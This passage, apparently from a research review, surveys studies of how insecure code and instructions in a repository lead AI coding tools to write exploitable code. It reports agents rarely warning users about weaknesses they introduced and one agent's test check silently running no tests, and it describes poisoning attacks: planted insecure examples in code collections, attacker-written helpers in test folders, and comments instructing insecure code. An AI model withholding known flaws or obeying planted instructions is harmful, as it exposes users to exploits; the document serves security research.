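Suppose `parceltrack` has a function, `fetch_secure()`, that checks certificates and reads the password from a protected store. If a tool retrieves the insecure test helper but not `fetch_secure()`, these figures suggest that the omission could matter as much as the bad example. Clear names also help. Giving safeguards neutral names throughout the repository lowered the secure pass rate by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise safeguards partly by name.

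### What the failure labels can show

The researchers also labelled 21,945 pieces of correct but exploitable code by what had gone wrong, and a piece could have more than one label. Most often, in 44% of cases, the context lacked the safeguards the task needed. In 16%, the safeguard was present but the model didn't use it, and in 10% the model called it but the exploit still worked. In 19%, the label was imitation, meaning the new code's structure closely resembled an example in the context.

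The 19% does not measure the share of failures that exemplars caused. A manual check found the imitation label correct 72% of the time, the lowest rate for any label. Even a correct label shows only that the two pieces of code look alike, and the model might have written the same unguarded code without seeing the exemplar.

With ordinary retrieval, 9.0 of every 100 generations had the imitation label. For ClaudeCode-Ret and ReACC-Hybrid, the two ordinary methods with published figures, the context contained an exemplar in about a fifth of all tasks. If an exemplar makes five or six more generations in 100 exploitable, having one in a fifth of contexts would add only about one exploitable generation per 100 overall. The true figure could be higher if some contexts held several exemplars, but most of the labelled code would probably have been exploitable even without an exemplar.

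Old insecure code can also cause harm when the model doesn't copy it. Some tasks were based on fixes that had changed several files, and in those tasks the other files stayed vulnerable. In 14% of the exploitable code written for these tasks, the model had protected its own section but then used an unchecked value from one of the unfixed files.

### Similar code in two projects

One version of the image library libjpeg-turbo came with a GIF reader that didn't check whether an image had a width or height of zero, so a malformed file could make the program divide by zero and crash. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205*, the flaw was in a command-line tool, not the library itself, and mainly threatened availability.

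Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the project's missing GIF code. The project's other image readers already rejected images with zero width or height, but four ordinary retrieval methods returned context without such a check. Given that context, the model wrote code that passed every functional test but broke on a zero-width GIF in every run. ReACC-Hybrid retrieved the reader for Targa, another image format, which included the check. The model reproduced it, and the resulting code resisted the exploit in every run.

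Similarity search was less helpful in OpenEMR, a medical records system. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record, because the page that saved amendments didn't check for the required permission. The permission appeared in another file, `demographics.php`, while the pages for listing and printing amendments had no check. Those pages closely resembled the missing code, so similarity search ranked them highly, and the models imitated them.

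| Context for the OpenEMR task | Secure generations out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Target file only | 0 |
| Ordinary retrieval methods | 3 at most |
| Reference context | 12 |

ClaudeCode-Ret found `demographics.php` but ranked it below pages that lacked a permission check, and only three of its 18 generations were secure. Even with the reference context, four generations checked the permission after the program had processed the request.

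The researchers chose OpenEMR because results differed more between conditions there than on any other access-control task, so it is not a typical case. It also can't show that the unchecked pages lowered security, since the models wrote no secure code even without them. The file being edited already contained a misleading check for a different permission. The case does show why similarity is a poor guide to safety. A search for code like the new function can return code with or without a permission check, and the rule the function should follow may be in a file that looks nothing like it.

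### What coding agents came across

Agents choose their own context, so they could in principle look for the missing rule. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-agent and Claude Code on all 145 tasks, for 1,305 runs. The agents could explore the whole repository but edit only the missing section.

The agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They came across an exemplar in 43% to 51% of runs on tasks that had one. Their search queries help explain these rates, since about 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and only 9% named a security concept. An agent writing the `parceltrack` client would be more likely to search for `requests.get` than for "certificate", and the search for `requests.get` would find the test helper.

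On the tasks with an exemplar, 61.6% of runs in which the agent came across one ended in correct but exploitable code, against 48.4% of the other runs. The 13.2-point gap is about twice the effect in the insertion test. This may be because an agent can read several exemplars, while the insertion test added one, but the two groups of runs also differ in other ways. Exemplars are easiest to find in projects that lack the guard almost everywhere, and those projects may offer fewer secure examples to learn from. An agent that reads more of a repository may also write more working code, some of it exploitable. Establishing the cause requires changing the repository before the agent starts, as Sun and colleagues did.

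Finding a safeguard was not enough either. In 41% of the runs in which the agent found one, it didn't use it. Those runs produced secure code only 15.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% when the agent found and used a safeguard and 12.7% when it never came across one.

Compared with the best retrieval method for the same model, the agents produced working code 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points more often, while their secure pass rates changed by −1.3 to +0.5 points. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2026), in *SecRepoBench*, found larger security gains on 318 tasks in C and C++. With simple retrieval, GPT-5 wrote code that passed the functional tests in 54.1% of tasks and was also secure in 39.3%. With the agent OpenHands, those rates rose to 79.6% and 51.3%. The share of tasks with correct but exploitable code, which is the difference between these rates, also nearly doubled, from 14.8% to 28.3%.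 The researchers didn't vary the insecure code in the repositories, so their results can't show how much of that increase came from imitation.

### When static analysis and exploits disagree

Most of the 36.8% disagreement between static analysis and exploits in Yu and colleagues' main comparison came from exploitable code that raised no alarm:

| Static analysis | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
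|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The exploit succeeded against 87% of the code that triggered an alarm, so an alarm was usually right. The absence of an alarm was much less reliable as a sign that code was safe, because the exploit also broke 63% of the 13,916 pieces of code without one. That share is high partly because the tasks were hard, and the exploit broke 76% of all the working code.

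Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, found a smaller gap in a different collection. Two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, reported no problems in 654 of 1,355 Python files. A language model picked out which of those 654 might still be vulnerable, and an agent attacked them and confirmed a weakness in 83 (12.7% of the 654). The true share may be higher, because the agent attacked only the files the model picked out, or lower, because the same model both suggested the weaknesses and judged the attacks. Most of the confirmed cases came from one set of deliberately risky programs.

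Neither analyser reported any weak password hashing in that collection, although the agent confirmed nine cases. A site would have this weakness if a model copied the MD5 hasher from Django's test settings into production.

Static analysis can also flag weaknesses that don't exist. Wang and colleagues reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts by hand and found that only 44.9% were real. The alerts in CASE-Bench were more reliable, probably because Yu and colleagues used queries written for each type of weakness and counted only alerts that involved the newly written code. Counting every alert from a general scan could greatly overstate the number of weaknesses.

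These errors can hide an effect of context. If a judge detects 60% of insecure programs and wrongly flags 27% of secure ones, then by the formula for an unreliable judge, the measured difference between two contexts would be about a third of the true one (0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33). A six-point rise in the share of working programs that are insecure would appear as a two-point rise.

That calculation assumes static analysis makes the same mistakes in both conditions, which may not be true. Ranking the thirteen retrieval methods by static analysis gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by exploits. Yu and colleagues conclude that static analysis alone would favour methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns. The first version of their benchmark, *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used static analysis as its measure and had no functional tests.

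Static analysis is more dependable when a study looks for weaknesses that a checker has already found. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark, but 80% to 94% in another built from analyser alarms. Huang and colleagues checked whether defects that CodeQL had flagged came back, so CodeQL probably caught most of those that did. A missing permission check like the one in OpenEMR is harder to catch because, unlike `verify=False`, it has no fixed form.

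### Where tests and documentation fit

Yu and colleagues don't report results by file role, so the 6.3 points can't be read as the effect of an insecure test file.

Their definition of an exemplar probably excludes many test files. A test helper that opens only files chosen by the developer handles no untrusted input, so an attacker can't exploit it. The experts would have had no reason to mark such a helper, even though it could still show a model an unsafe pattern. Most of the exemplars they marked are therefore probably product code, such as the unchecked pages in OpenEMR.

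The only condition that explicitly includes documentation adds the README to files ranked by BM25. Compared with the target file alone, that condition raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 3.0 points and left the secure pass rate almost unchanged. No condition used the same files without the README, so the rise could have come entirely from the other files.

The weaknesses also differ from those in `parceltrack`. Memory errors, injection and access control make up 132 of the 145 tasks, so at most 13 involve weak cryptography or disabled certificate checks. Six projects supply 67 of the tasks, but weighting every project equally hardly changed the comparison of retrieval methods.

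A direct test would need new examples, because the existing labels leave out code that is harmless where it runs. Researchers could label unsafe patterns in tests and READMEs, insert them into the same contexts with and without their file paths, and run the same exploits against the product code the model writes.

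## Experiments on coding agents working in whole repositories

In the runs that Yu and colleagues recorded, agents wrote exploitable code more often after coming across an insecure exemplar, but the runs also differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, made copies of a project that differed only in the related code, meaning existing code that does a similar job to the code the agent has to write. They then gave each agent the same task in different copies.

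In `parceltrack`, the task might be to write a client for one delivery company. In one copy of the project, an existing client for another company checks certificates. In a second copy, that client skips the check, and a third copy has no existing client. The request and the security test are the same for all three, so any difference in the results comes from the existing client or from chance.

Comparing the first two copies is also fairer than using irrelevant code as the control, because secure and insecure clients both show the model how to make the request.

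### Web applications with finished neighbours

In each of the 96 tasks in the first study, the agent has to write the server side of a small web application, such as one that stores text templates and fills in their blanks. The tasks combine 24 applications from an existing benchmark, AutoBaxBench, with four programming frameworks, one each for Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. The agent gets a README with the requirements and a formal list of the web addresses that the application must serve.

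The folders next to the new application hold up to five finished applications in the same framework. The new application doesn't depend on them, and the request doesn't mention them. Each finished application could have at least one type of weakness that could also occur in the new one. The study covers seven types, including SQL injection, path traversal and poorly protected passwords. Two models wrote the first versions of the finished applications. The researchers then prepared a patch for each weakness so they could add or remove a safeguard while the application still passed its functional tests.

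An implementation succeeded only if it passed every functional test and withstood every exploit. The study tested Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 models. Each agent attempted every task three times per condition, for 288 runs. The table shows the change in secure pass rate, in percentage points, compared with runs without neighbours. The gain for Opus 5 and the fall for GPT-5.6 Sol are derived from the paper's other figures.

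| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

With insecure neighbours, about 29 fewer of the 864 runs succeeded, and with secure neighbours, about 38 more did. Chance could account for some of this. If half the runs succeed and all runs are independent, the margin of error is about eight points for one agent and five for the average. The true margin is probably narrower because every condition uses the same tasks. All three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, and the 7.8-point gap between those two conditions is larger than the rough five-point margin for the average.

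The researchers also found that, for all three agents, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one, and five secure neighbours brought more benefit than one. But in this test they had told the agents to follow the structure and style of the existing services, which itself strengthens both effects. The result therefore doesn't show how much the number of neighbours matters in an ordinary request.

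It also doesn't show that repetition is the cause. One neighbour may share only a single type of weakness with the new application, while five can cover several types between them. A test of repetition alone would use five neighbours that all contain the same weakness.

### Missing code in C and C++ projects

The second study used five real projects: FFmpeg (video software), Ghostscript (a document interpreter), libxml2 (an XML library), c-blosc2 (a compression library) and OpenSC (smart card software). As in CASE-Bench, the researchers removed the code around a known vulnerability and asked the agent to write it again, using a description of what the code should do that didn't mention the weakness.

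The repositories already contained related code, so the researchers edited it to get a secure and an insecure copy of each project. If most of the similar places had the safeguard, they kept the original as the secure copy and removed the safeguard to make the insecure one. If most lacked it, they did the reverse. They then confirmed that in both copies the exploit worked against the old vulnerable code and failed against the official fix, so the edits had neither removed the weakness nor opened a second way to trigger it.

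This study added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent attempted the 20 pairs of tasks five times, for 100 runs in the secure copies and 100 in the insecure ones. All five agents did worse in the insecure copies, by 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points (35.4 on average).

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. It succeeded in 91.0% of runs in the secure copies and 42.0% in the insecure ones, so unsuccessful outputs rose from 9 to 58 per 100. Some of the 58 may not be vulnerable, because the count includes any code that failed to build and any run that ran out of time. Each task had only five runs per copy, so one or two unusual tasks can't explain the net loss of 49 successes. At least ten of the 20 tasks must have had fewer successes in the insecure copies.

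### The missing bounds check in OpenSC

In one of these tasks, OpenSC has to create a file on a smart card. It builds the file's path by copying the path of the folder and adding a two-byte number. The agent had to write this step for a family of cards called SetCOS. The project already had similar code for another family, MyEID, shown here in simplified form:

```c
*p = folder_path;
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)   /* the safeguard */
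    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
p->value[p->len++] = id / 256;        /* first byte */
p->value[p->len++] = id % 256;        /* second byte */
```

The program keeps the path in a fixed-size array. Suppose the array holds 16 bytes and the folder's path already fills 15. Without the check, the program writes the first byte of the number in the last place and the second byte over whatever comes next in memory. The check stops the program before it writes either byte.

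In the published run from the secure copy of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for similar functions, opened the MyEID file and copied the block, including the check. The resulting code built successfully and withstood the exploit. In the insecure copy, the agent also found the MyEID code, wrote that it matched the requested behaviour and copied it. That block had no check, and the exploit crashed the program.

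The agent followed the same existing code in both runs, so whether its own code was secure depended on which version of that code it found. A functional test with a short path would have passed either way.

### Comparing the two studies

The gap between results with insecure related code and results with secure related code is 35.4 points in C and C++ and 7.8 points in the backend results, so it is about four and a half times as large in C and C++. The 3.4-point backend fall is not comparable with the 35.4-point gap because it compares insecure neighbours with none.

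Some of the 35.4 points may come from secure code helping the models. In the backend study, secure neighbouring code accounted for 4.4 of the 7.8 points. The C and C++ study has no similar breakdown, because the missing code relies on the rest of the project and the researchers could not define a neutral copy. GPT-5.6 Sol's 49-point gap would be mostly harm from insecure code if the model would have succeeded in 85 of 100 runs without any example, but mostly benefit from secure code if it would have succeeded in only 50.

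Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in C and C++ because those tasks require the agent to study the surrounding project, while it can ignore the neighbours in the backend tasks. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their languages, weaknesses and tests. The backend tests try exploits for several types of weakness, and an implementation fails if any one of them succeeds, so copying a second weakness doesn't change the score. The 7.8 points could therefore understate how many weaknesses spread.

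### Task selection and the build check

The researchers chose the C and C++ tasks because the project had similar code elsewhere. Of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, 804 had a fix that changed only one function, and an automatic search found similar code for 253 of those. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20. If the rest of the 253 would have passed review at the same rate, about one in eight of the single-function cases has a suitable match. The 35.4-point gap applies to cases like these, and an agent has less to copy when the project contains no close match.

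The edits also made one copy in each pair more uniform than many real projects, which often contain both secure and insecure versions of the same operation. An agent in a mixed project would probably do better than in the insecure copies and worse than in the secure ones.

The functional check was weaker than in the backend study. The C and C++ descriptions leave some details open, so the researchers counted code as working if the project built. A function that always returns an error could pass this check and also withstand the exploit. The functional tests in CASE-Bench prevented this. Both the 91.0% and the 42.0% may therefore include code that doesn't work, but this would distort the gap only if such code were more common in one copy than in the other.

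The models may also have seen these public projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs, but the agents had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64.0% of its reasoning records. Familiarity could have raised the success rate in both copies, but it can't easily explain why the rate was so much lower in the insecure copies.

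The backend neighbours were complete applications, and the MyEID code is part of the OpenSC product. Neither study reports separate results for tests or documentation. The seven backend weakness types also exclude hardcoded keys and disabled certificate checks, which are the two weaknesses in the `parceltrack` files.

### Weaknesses that don't apply to the new code

In another backend test, the researchers chose neighbours whose possible weaknesses could not occur in the new application. For example, one task is a generator of text banners, which is open to path traversal and command injection (making the server run an attacker's command), whereas a software licence service is open to SQL injection, poorly protected passwords and missing permission checks. These secure and insecure neighbours produced only small changes, with no consistent direction across the agents, even though the request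 included an instruction to follow the existing style.

The researchers then introduced a single type of weakness into the neighbours and kept them secure against the others. The new code failed more security tests for that type. Failures rose most for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (letting one user's text run as code in another user's browser). Failures for the other types changed little and inconsistently.

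These results support local copying over author inference, but they are a weak test of author inference. The neighbouring applications were tidy and worked, so the missing safeguards were the only sign of a careless author. A project with broken tests, confusing names and abandoned code would give a model much more evidence of carelessness.

The rise for credentials is the result that most closely matches the Django test settings, because the benchmark's exploits check for passwords stored as plain text or with weak hashing. But the examples were product code, so a model might treat the same hasher differently in a file labelled as a test.

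### What the agents said afterwards

The researchers questioned three of the agents about vulnerable code the agents had written in the insecure C and C++ copies. They started two separate conversations from the end of each run. In one, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs, and in the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They classified the answers by hand, counting a review only if the agent named the specific weakness and an explanation only if the agent said that its code followed another place with a similar weakness.

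| Answer | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review found the weakness | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| Explanation cited similar vulnerable code | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

The samples are small. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra correspond to 33 vulnerable implementations each, out of 60 runs.

Without a prompt to review, the agents seldom warned the user. Two language models judged the final messages of all five agents. They found warnings about the weakness for 11.8% of the vulnerable implementations by Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% of those by Claude Opus 5, and none of those by GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

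Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can put consistency with the project ahead of what they know about security. In the reviews, the models could often find the weakness when asked, but they may not have noticed it while writing the code, because the original request did not prompt them to look for bugs.

The model's later explanation of its code isn't proof of cause either. The model writes the explanation with the whole session in its context, including the file it copied from, so it could plausibly answer "I followed the existing code" even if it would have left out the check without that file. The researchers also asked only about vulnerable code from the insecure copies, so there are no explanations of secure code for comparison. The paired experiment is better evidence of cause because it shows what happened when the existing code changed.

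### Clean and messy versions of the same project

Other experiments on agents vary the existing code or documentation, but most measure only whether the agent completes the task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) uses clean and messy versions of six Java and Python projects. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells a code checker, and they measured cleanliness by the number of problems the checker reported. The two versions of each project behaved the same from the outside, but the messy one had flaws such as duplicated logic, dead code and very long functions.

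Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in both the cleaner and the messier version of its project, for 660 runs. It passed practically the same share of hidden tests in both, 91.3% in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones. In the cleaner versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

In the 2021 Codex test, buggy examples led to worse code. The messy projects in the newer study still worked, so together the results suggest that a faulty example may do more harm than an untidy one. But the models are almost five years apart, and the newer study did not test security.

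### Instruction files that conflict with the code

Many projects now have a file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, with instructions for coding agents on how to build, test and extend the project. Agents load this file automatically at the start of a session, whereas they usually have to find a README or test helper themselves.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when an instruction file contradicts the existing code. In 160 runs without a countermeasure, Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

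The researchers think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as tool output, which models learn to give less weight. If so, a README that an agent opens during a search may influence the agent no more than a test helper would, while the same advice in `AGENTS.md` could have a much stronger effect.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between two designs. They chose the better design in every scored decision when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended the worse design. Both studies concern general coding choices, and neither shows whether agents follow insecure advice as readily.

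Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three outdated lines from real instruction files, which gave a test command, a code location and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs with two models, agents fixed small bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or removed. They used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed the outdated procedure in about two thirds, but never went to the outdated location, because none of those tasks required it. If agents treat examples the same way, the password in the `parceltrack` README will probably matter most when the task requires logging in to the server.

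The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction file they had. But the outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed. In 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had that command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Shortening the output hid the error, so the command appeared to succeed. None of the agents corrected the instruction file.

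Deleting documentation would test its influence more directly. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) removed Markdown files, example code and the `docs/` folder from repositories. Instruction files written by a language model then tended to help agents more than ones written by developers. Insecure examples often appear in the kinds of files the researchers removed, but they measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether the new code was secure. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also measured only task success, and found that instruction files had no effect on it.

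### Test passwords and advice against safeguards

Two further studies did measure a security outcome. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on instruction files that conflicted with comments in the code. In one condition, `AGENTS.md` told the agent to put service passwords directly into the source code to make testing easier, while comments warned that this was dangerous. In the reverse condition, the file prohibited hardcoded passwords and the comments favored hardcoding them for convenience. Three small models each worked through 12 requests in a row, ten times per condition.

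GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly went against the file's instructions and left the passwords out when the comments favored security. The models mostly kept to the secure rule if the comments favored convenience instead. This suggests that a warning beside an insecure test setting could have some effect.

The scoring makes the first result less certain. The researchers searched the new code for the supplied passwords, so an agent that left one out by mistake also counted as disobeying. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 left passwords out even without comments, and a second check by a language model suggested that these were probably mistakes. The comments also contained written arguments, so the study doesn't show what the agents would have done with existing code that contained passwords but no argument.

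In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) ran exploits against the code that agents wrote. They selected 36 tasks from SecRepoBench and added an instruction file that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering. The file contained no vulnerable code and did not mention security. One version recommended the practice in moderate terms, and the other insisted on it.

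The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points across three agents and two versions of the file, and four of the six changes were improvements. Adding the file worsened the security result in 15 of 204 comparisons and improved it in another 15. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so chance could explain any change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the 6.3-point rise that Yu and colleagues found after adding one insecure exemplar.

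Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed more about the instruction file than the agents in the C and C++ study did about their vulnerable code. It named the file in about two thirds of its final messages and once warned that the code could still fail on malformed input. The other two agents, both built on the open-source tool OpenCode, mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning, which a developer may never read.

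In 18 sessions, the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning. In three of those sessions, the model wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file, and in two the opposite happened. In one of the three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided to disregard the file but still wrote code that failed the exploit test.

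## Experiments with deliberately planted examples and instructions

Sun and colleagues chose which copies of a project contained insecure code. An attacker who can get a file merged into a real project could likewise add insecure code to it.

An accidental insecure example matches a later request only by luck, but an attacker can write one to match a request they expect, because public projects often discuss their plans openly. If the `parceltrack` issue list includes upcoming support for a certain delivery company, an attacker could contribute a test helper for that company with certificate checks switched off. The helper could then be the closest match when somebody asks an AI tool to write the client. The attacker can also put the helper where shortcuts look normal and some scanners don't check, such as the test folder.

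Experiments on planted material differ mainly in what they let the attacker know and change. Nearly all of them start with the planted text already in place, so their success rates don't reflect how hard it is for an attacker to get it there.

### Planted examples in a code collection

A retrieval system can search a knowledge base instead of the developer's own project. A knowledge base is a large collection of code that the system's operator has gathered, often from public repositories. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted vulnerable functions in such a collection. They assumed an attacker who can add code to it but can't see or change the retrieval system or the model.

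The roughly 12,050 functions came from published vulnerabilities in C, C++, Java and Python. Each had a vulnerable version, a fixed version and a description of what the function does. The researchers put the fixed versions in the collection and used the descriptions as requests. The system retrieved one example per request, and one of four models (GPT-4o or one of three smaller open models) wrote the function.

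In the first scenario, the attacker knows the request and plants the vulnerable function that best fits it. In the second, the attacker doesn't know what anyone will ask for and plants vulnerable versions of the kinds of functions common in the collection.

The study's vulnerability rate is the share of outputs that another language model judged to be vulnerable. The researchers did not run exploits or functional tests. When they tested the judge on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, it caught 72% to 80% of the vulnerable ones, and its precision implies that it also flagged 12% to 19% of the fixed ones. Errors of that size would make the measured difference about 40% smaller than the true one, so the planted examples may have done more harm than the figures show. False alarms also inflate the rate for the clean collection.

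The table gives averages for the four models, using the better of two retrieval methods, which compares meaning.

| Planted examples | Requests that retrieved a planted example | Vulnerable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% |
| One, matched to the request | 38% | 42% |
| About 2,400, unmatched | 9% | 32% |
| About 9,600, unmatched | 35% | 42% |
| About 12,050, unmatched | 42% | 47% |

When an attacker could predict a request, planting one example for it did as much harm as planting about 9,600 without knowing the request. The system used only the example that best matched the request, so it passed over most of the untargeted examples in favor of a secure function that matched better. The number of requests the untargeted examples reached grew in proportion to the number planted, which suggests that each was useful for little more than the one request it happened to match.

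An attacker who knows the request doesn't have to plant examples for all the others, but their examples don't seem more likely to make the model write vulnerable code once retrieved. When about 40% of requests retrieved a planted example, between 42% and 47% of the outputs were vulnerable, whether or not the attacker knew the request.

Lin and colleagues say that a single planted example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. That figure is for the model CodeLlama, whose rate was already 29% with the clean collection. Each request had its own planted example, so the study doesn't show that one bad function can compromise half of everything a tool writes.

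Planted examples still had a large effect when they reached the model. Only 38% of requests retrieved the example, so the average rise of 17.5 points implies a rise of about 46 points among those requests. In CASE-Bench, adding one insecure exemplar raised the share of exploitable code by only about 6 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the requests in Lin's study described functions whose vulnerable versions were available to plant. The planted example could therefore be an almost finished answer with one check missing, and it replaced a secure answer. In CASE-Bench, the exemplar was related code, and the model also had the rest of the file and other context.

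The second retrieval method, BM25, was much worse at finding relevant code, which weakened the attack. It retrieved the single matched example for only 5% of requests, and the average vulnerability rate rose from 26% to 31%. Some of that rise may be noise, because with nine planted examples, CodeLlama's rate rose by 10 points even though BM25 retrieved one of them for only 7% of requests. The other 93% of prompts should have been almost unchanged, so the model or the judge must have responded differently to similar input.

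Lin and colleagues also found more vulnerable output when the retrieved code closely resembled the request. In the first scenario, the rate of vulnerable output was 53% in the most similar group and 28% in the least similar. But 42% of the retrieved code was vulnerable in the most similar group and 8% in the least similar, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of the vulnerable code. Retrieving three examples instead of one raised the rate only from 46% to 49%.

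### Examples built for a chosen task

The attacker in Lin's study can plant only already published vulnerabilities. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested an attacker who writes the example, choosing both the task it fits and the weakness it contains. They assumed this attacker can publish code in a source that the operator later adds to the collection. The attacker can guess what developers will ask for but not their exact words, and knows nothing about the retrieval system or the model.

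The researchers made 85 insecure functions in Java and C, covering ten types of weakness, and added them to a collection of 12,053 secure ones. Each planted function matched one task, and together they made up 0.7% of the collection. For each request, the system gave the model the three closest matches from the collection, and the planted function was among them all 85 times.

Code Llama then wrote code with the chosen weakness in 79 of 85 cases (93%), and two other open models did so in 68 (80%). When the researchers replaced the planted functions with secure versions, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 cases (29%). The difference of 64 percentage points is the best estimate of the attack's effect, because both conditions gave the model a matching solution to the same task.

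This makes a matched example look more dangerous than the earlier study did, partly because it reached the model every time rather than in 38% of cases. Some of that difference arose because the system had room for three examples instead of one, and because the researchers wrote requests that described the planted functions' tasks. The exact wording of the requests mattered little. Rephrasing them left all 85 functions among the top three and reduced the number of successes by only one.

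On four weaknesses that both studies tested, Gadey and colleagues report a success rate of 97% for their attack and 67% for the earlier one. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the 30-point gap isn't a reliable measure of the improvement. They also say that the earlier attack often needs several planted examples per request, but in Lin's results the first example accounted for most of the effect.

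The results also depend on which language model judges whether an output has the chosen weakness. Of 85 outputs from one of the open models, the first judge found the weakness in 68, and a second, smaller judge found it in all 85.

The insecure code was responsible for nearly all of the effect. The attack still succeeded in 77 cases when the researchers left out the misleading text they had added to the functions. An accidental example that fitted the request just as well might therefore do almost as much harm, but accidental examples rarely fit so well. In a test of 50 requests that the researchers had not planned for, the system retrieved a planted function for eight, and six of those eight outputs were vulnerable. Some of the six might have been vulnerable anyway, since the models also wrote insecure code from secure examples. A defence called CodeGuarder, which adds security advice to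 the prompt, reduced the success rates but left them at 40% or more.

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a contributor with commit rights whose merged edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged. It reports that such edits led eight models to write vulnerable code in 52% of attacks on average. In INSEC, an earlier attack on generated code by Jenko and colleagues, the attacker controls an editor extension that can add text to the developer's prompt.

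### Insecure instructions in comments

In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested instructions to write insecure code rather than examples of it, so their results measure whether models follow instructions. They assumed an attacker who can influence some of the text the model receives, such as a file in a shared repository, but not the model itself or the developer's request.

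In one experiment, ten models completed 700 unfinished pieces of a web application written in Python. Each piece included a comment with an instruction to do something insecure. For comparison, each model completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Five automatic detectors checked the code, and an output counted as vulnerable if any of them found a weakness of at least medium severity.

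| Condition | Vulnerable outputs, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Comments with insecure instructions | 77.4% to 92.3% |
| Ordinary tasks with harmless comments | 1.7% to 5.1% |

The two conditions used different tasks, so the difference cannot be attributed to the comments alone. Every task with an insecure instruction took input from a web user and passed it to a sensitive operation, such as a database query. Most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to create a vulnerability. A model might have written insecure code for many of the web tasks without being told to. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that isolating the effect would take tasks that differ only in the instruction.

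The scoring adds to the uncertainty because a weakness counted even if it was not the one the comment asked for, and the detectors could flag insecure code that was already in the unfinished piece. Without the detector that searches for known patterns, the rates under attack fell to about 62–79% for eight of the models and 46–54% for the other two, still far above the rates for ordinary tasks.

The request also told the model to complete the parts that the comments marked, so the developer was in effect asking it to follow the comments. A model that obeys then might ignore the same instruction in a README it retrieved for another reason. The researchers say they did not test the full attack, in which a harmless request and a malicious instruction arrive in separate files.

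All ten models were small, with 3 to 13 billion openly available parameters. Within that range, size made no clear difference. Models trained to follow instructions were no more likely to produce vulnerable code, doing so in 84.5% of cases on average, compared with 86.5% for models without that training. The study excluded the large commercial models that most programmers use, which have had more safety training. Screening the finished code caught many of the vulnerable outputs but not all.

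Santos de Moura and colleagues also planted files that advised agents to leave out defensive checks, but these instructions had no consistent effect on the code. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew what type of weakness each task could have and whose file was the only instruction file in the repository. These results don't necessarily conflict with Munir's. The comments in Munir's study called for a particular insecure operation exactly where the model was writing, while the planted files gave general advice about a whole project. The models and scoring also differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered most.

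### Poisoned documentation

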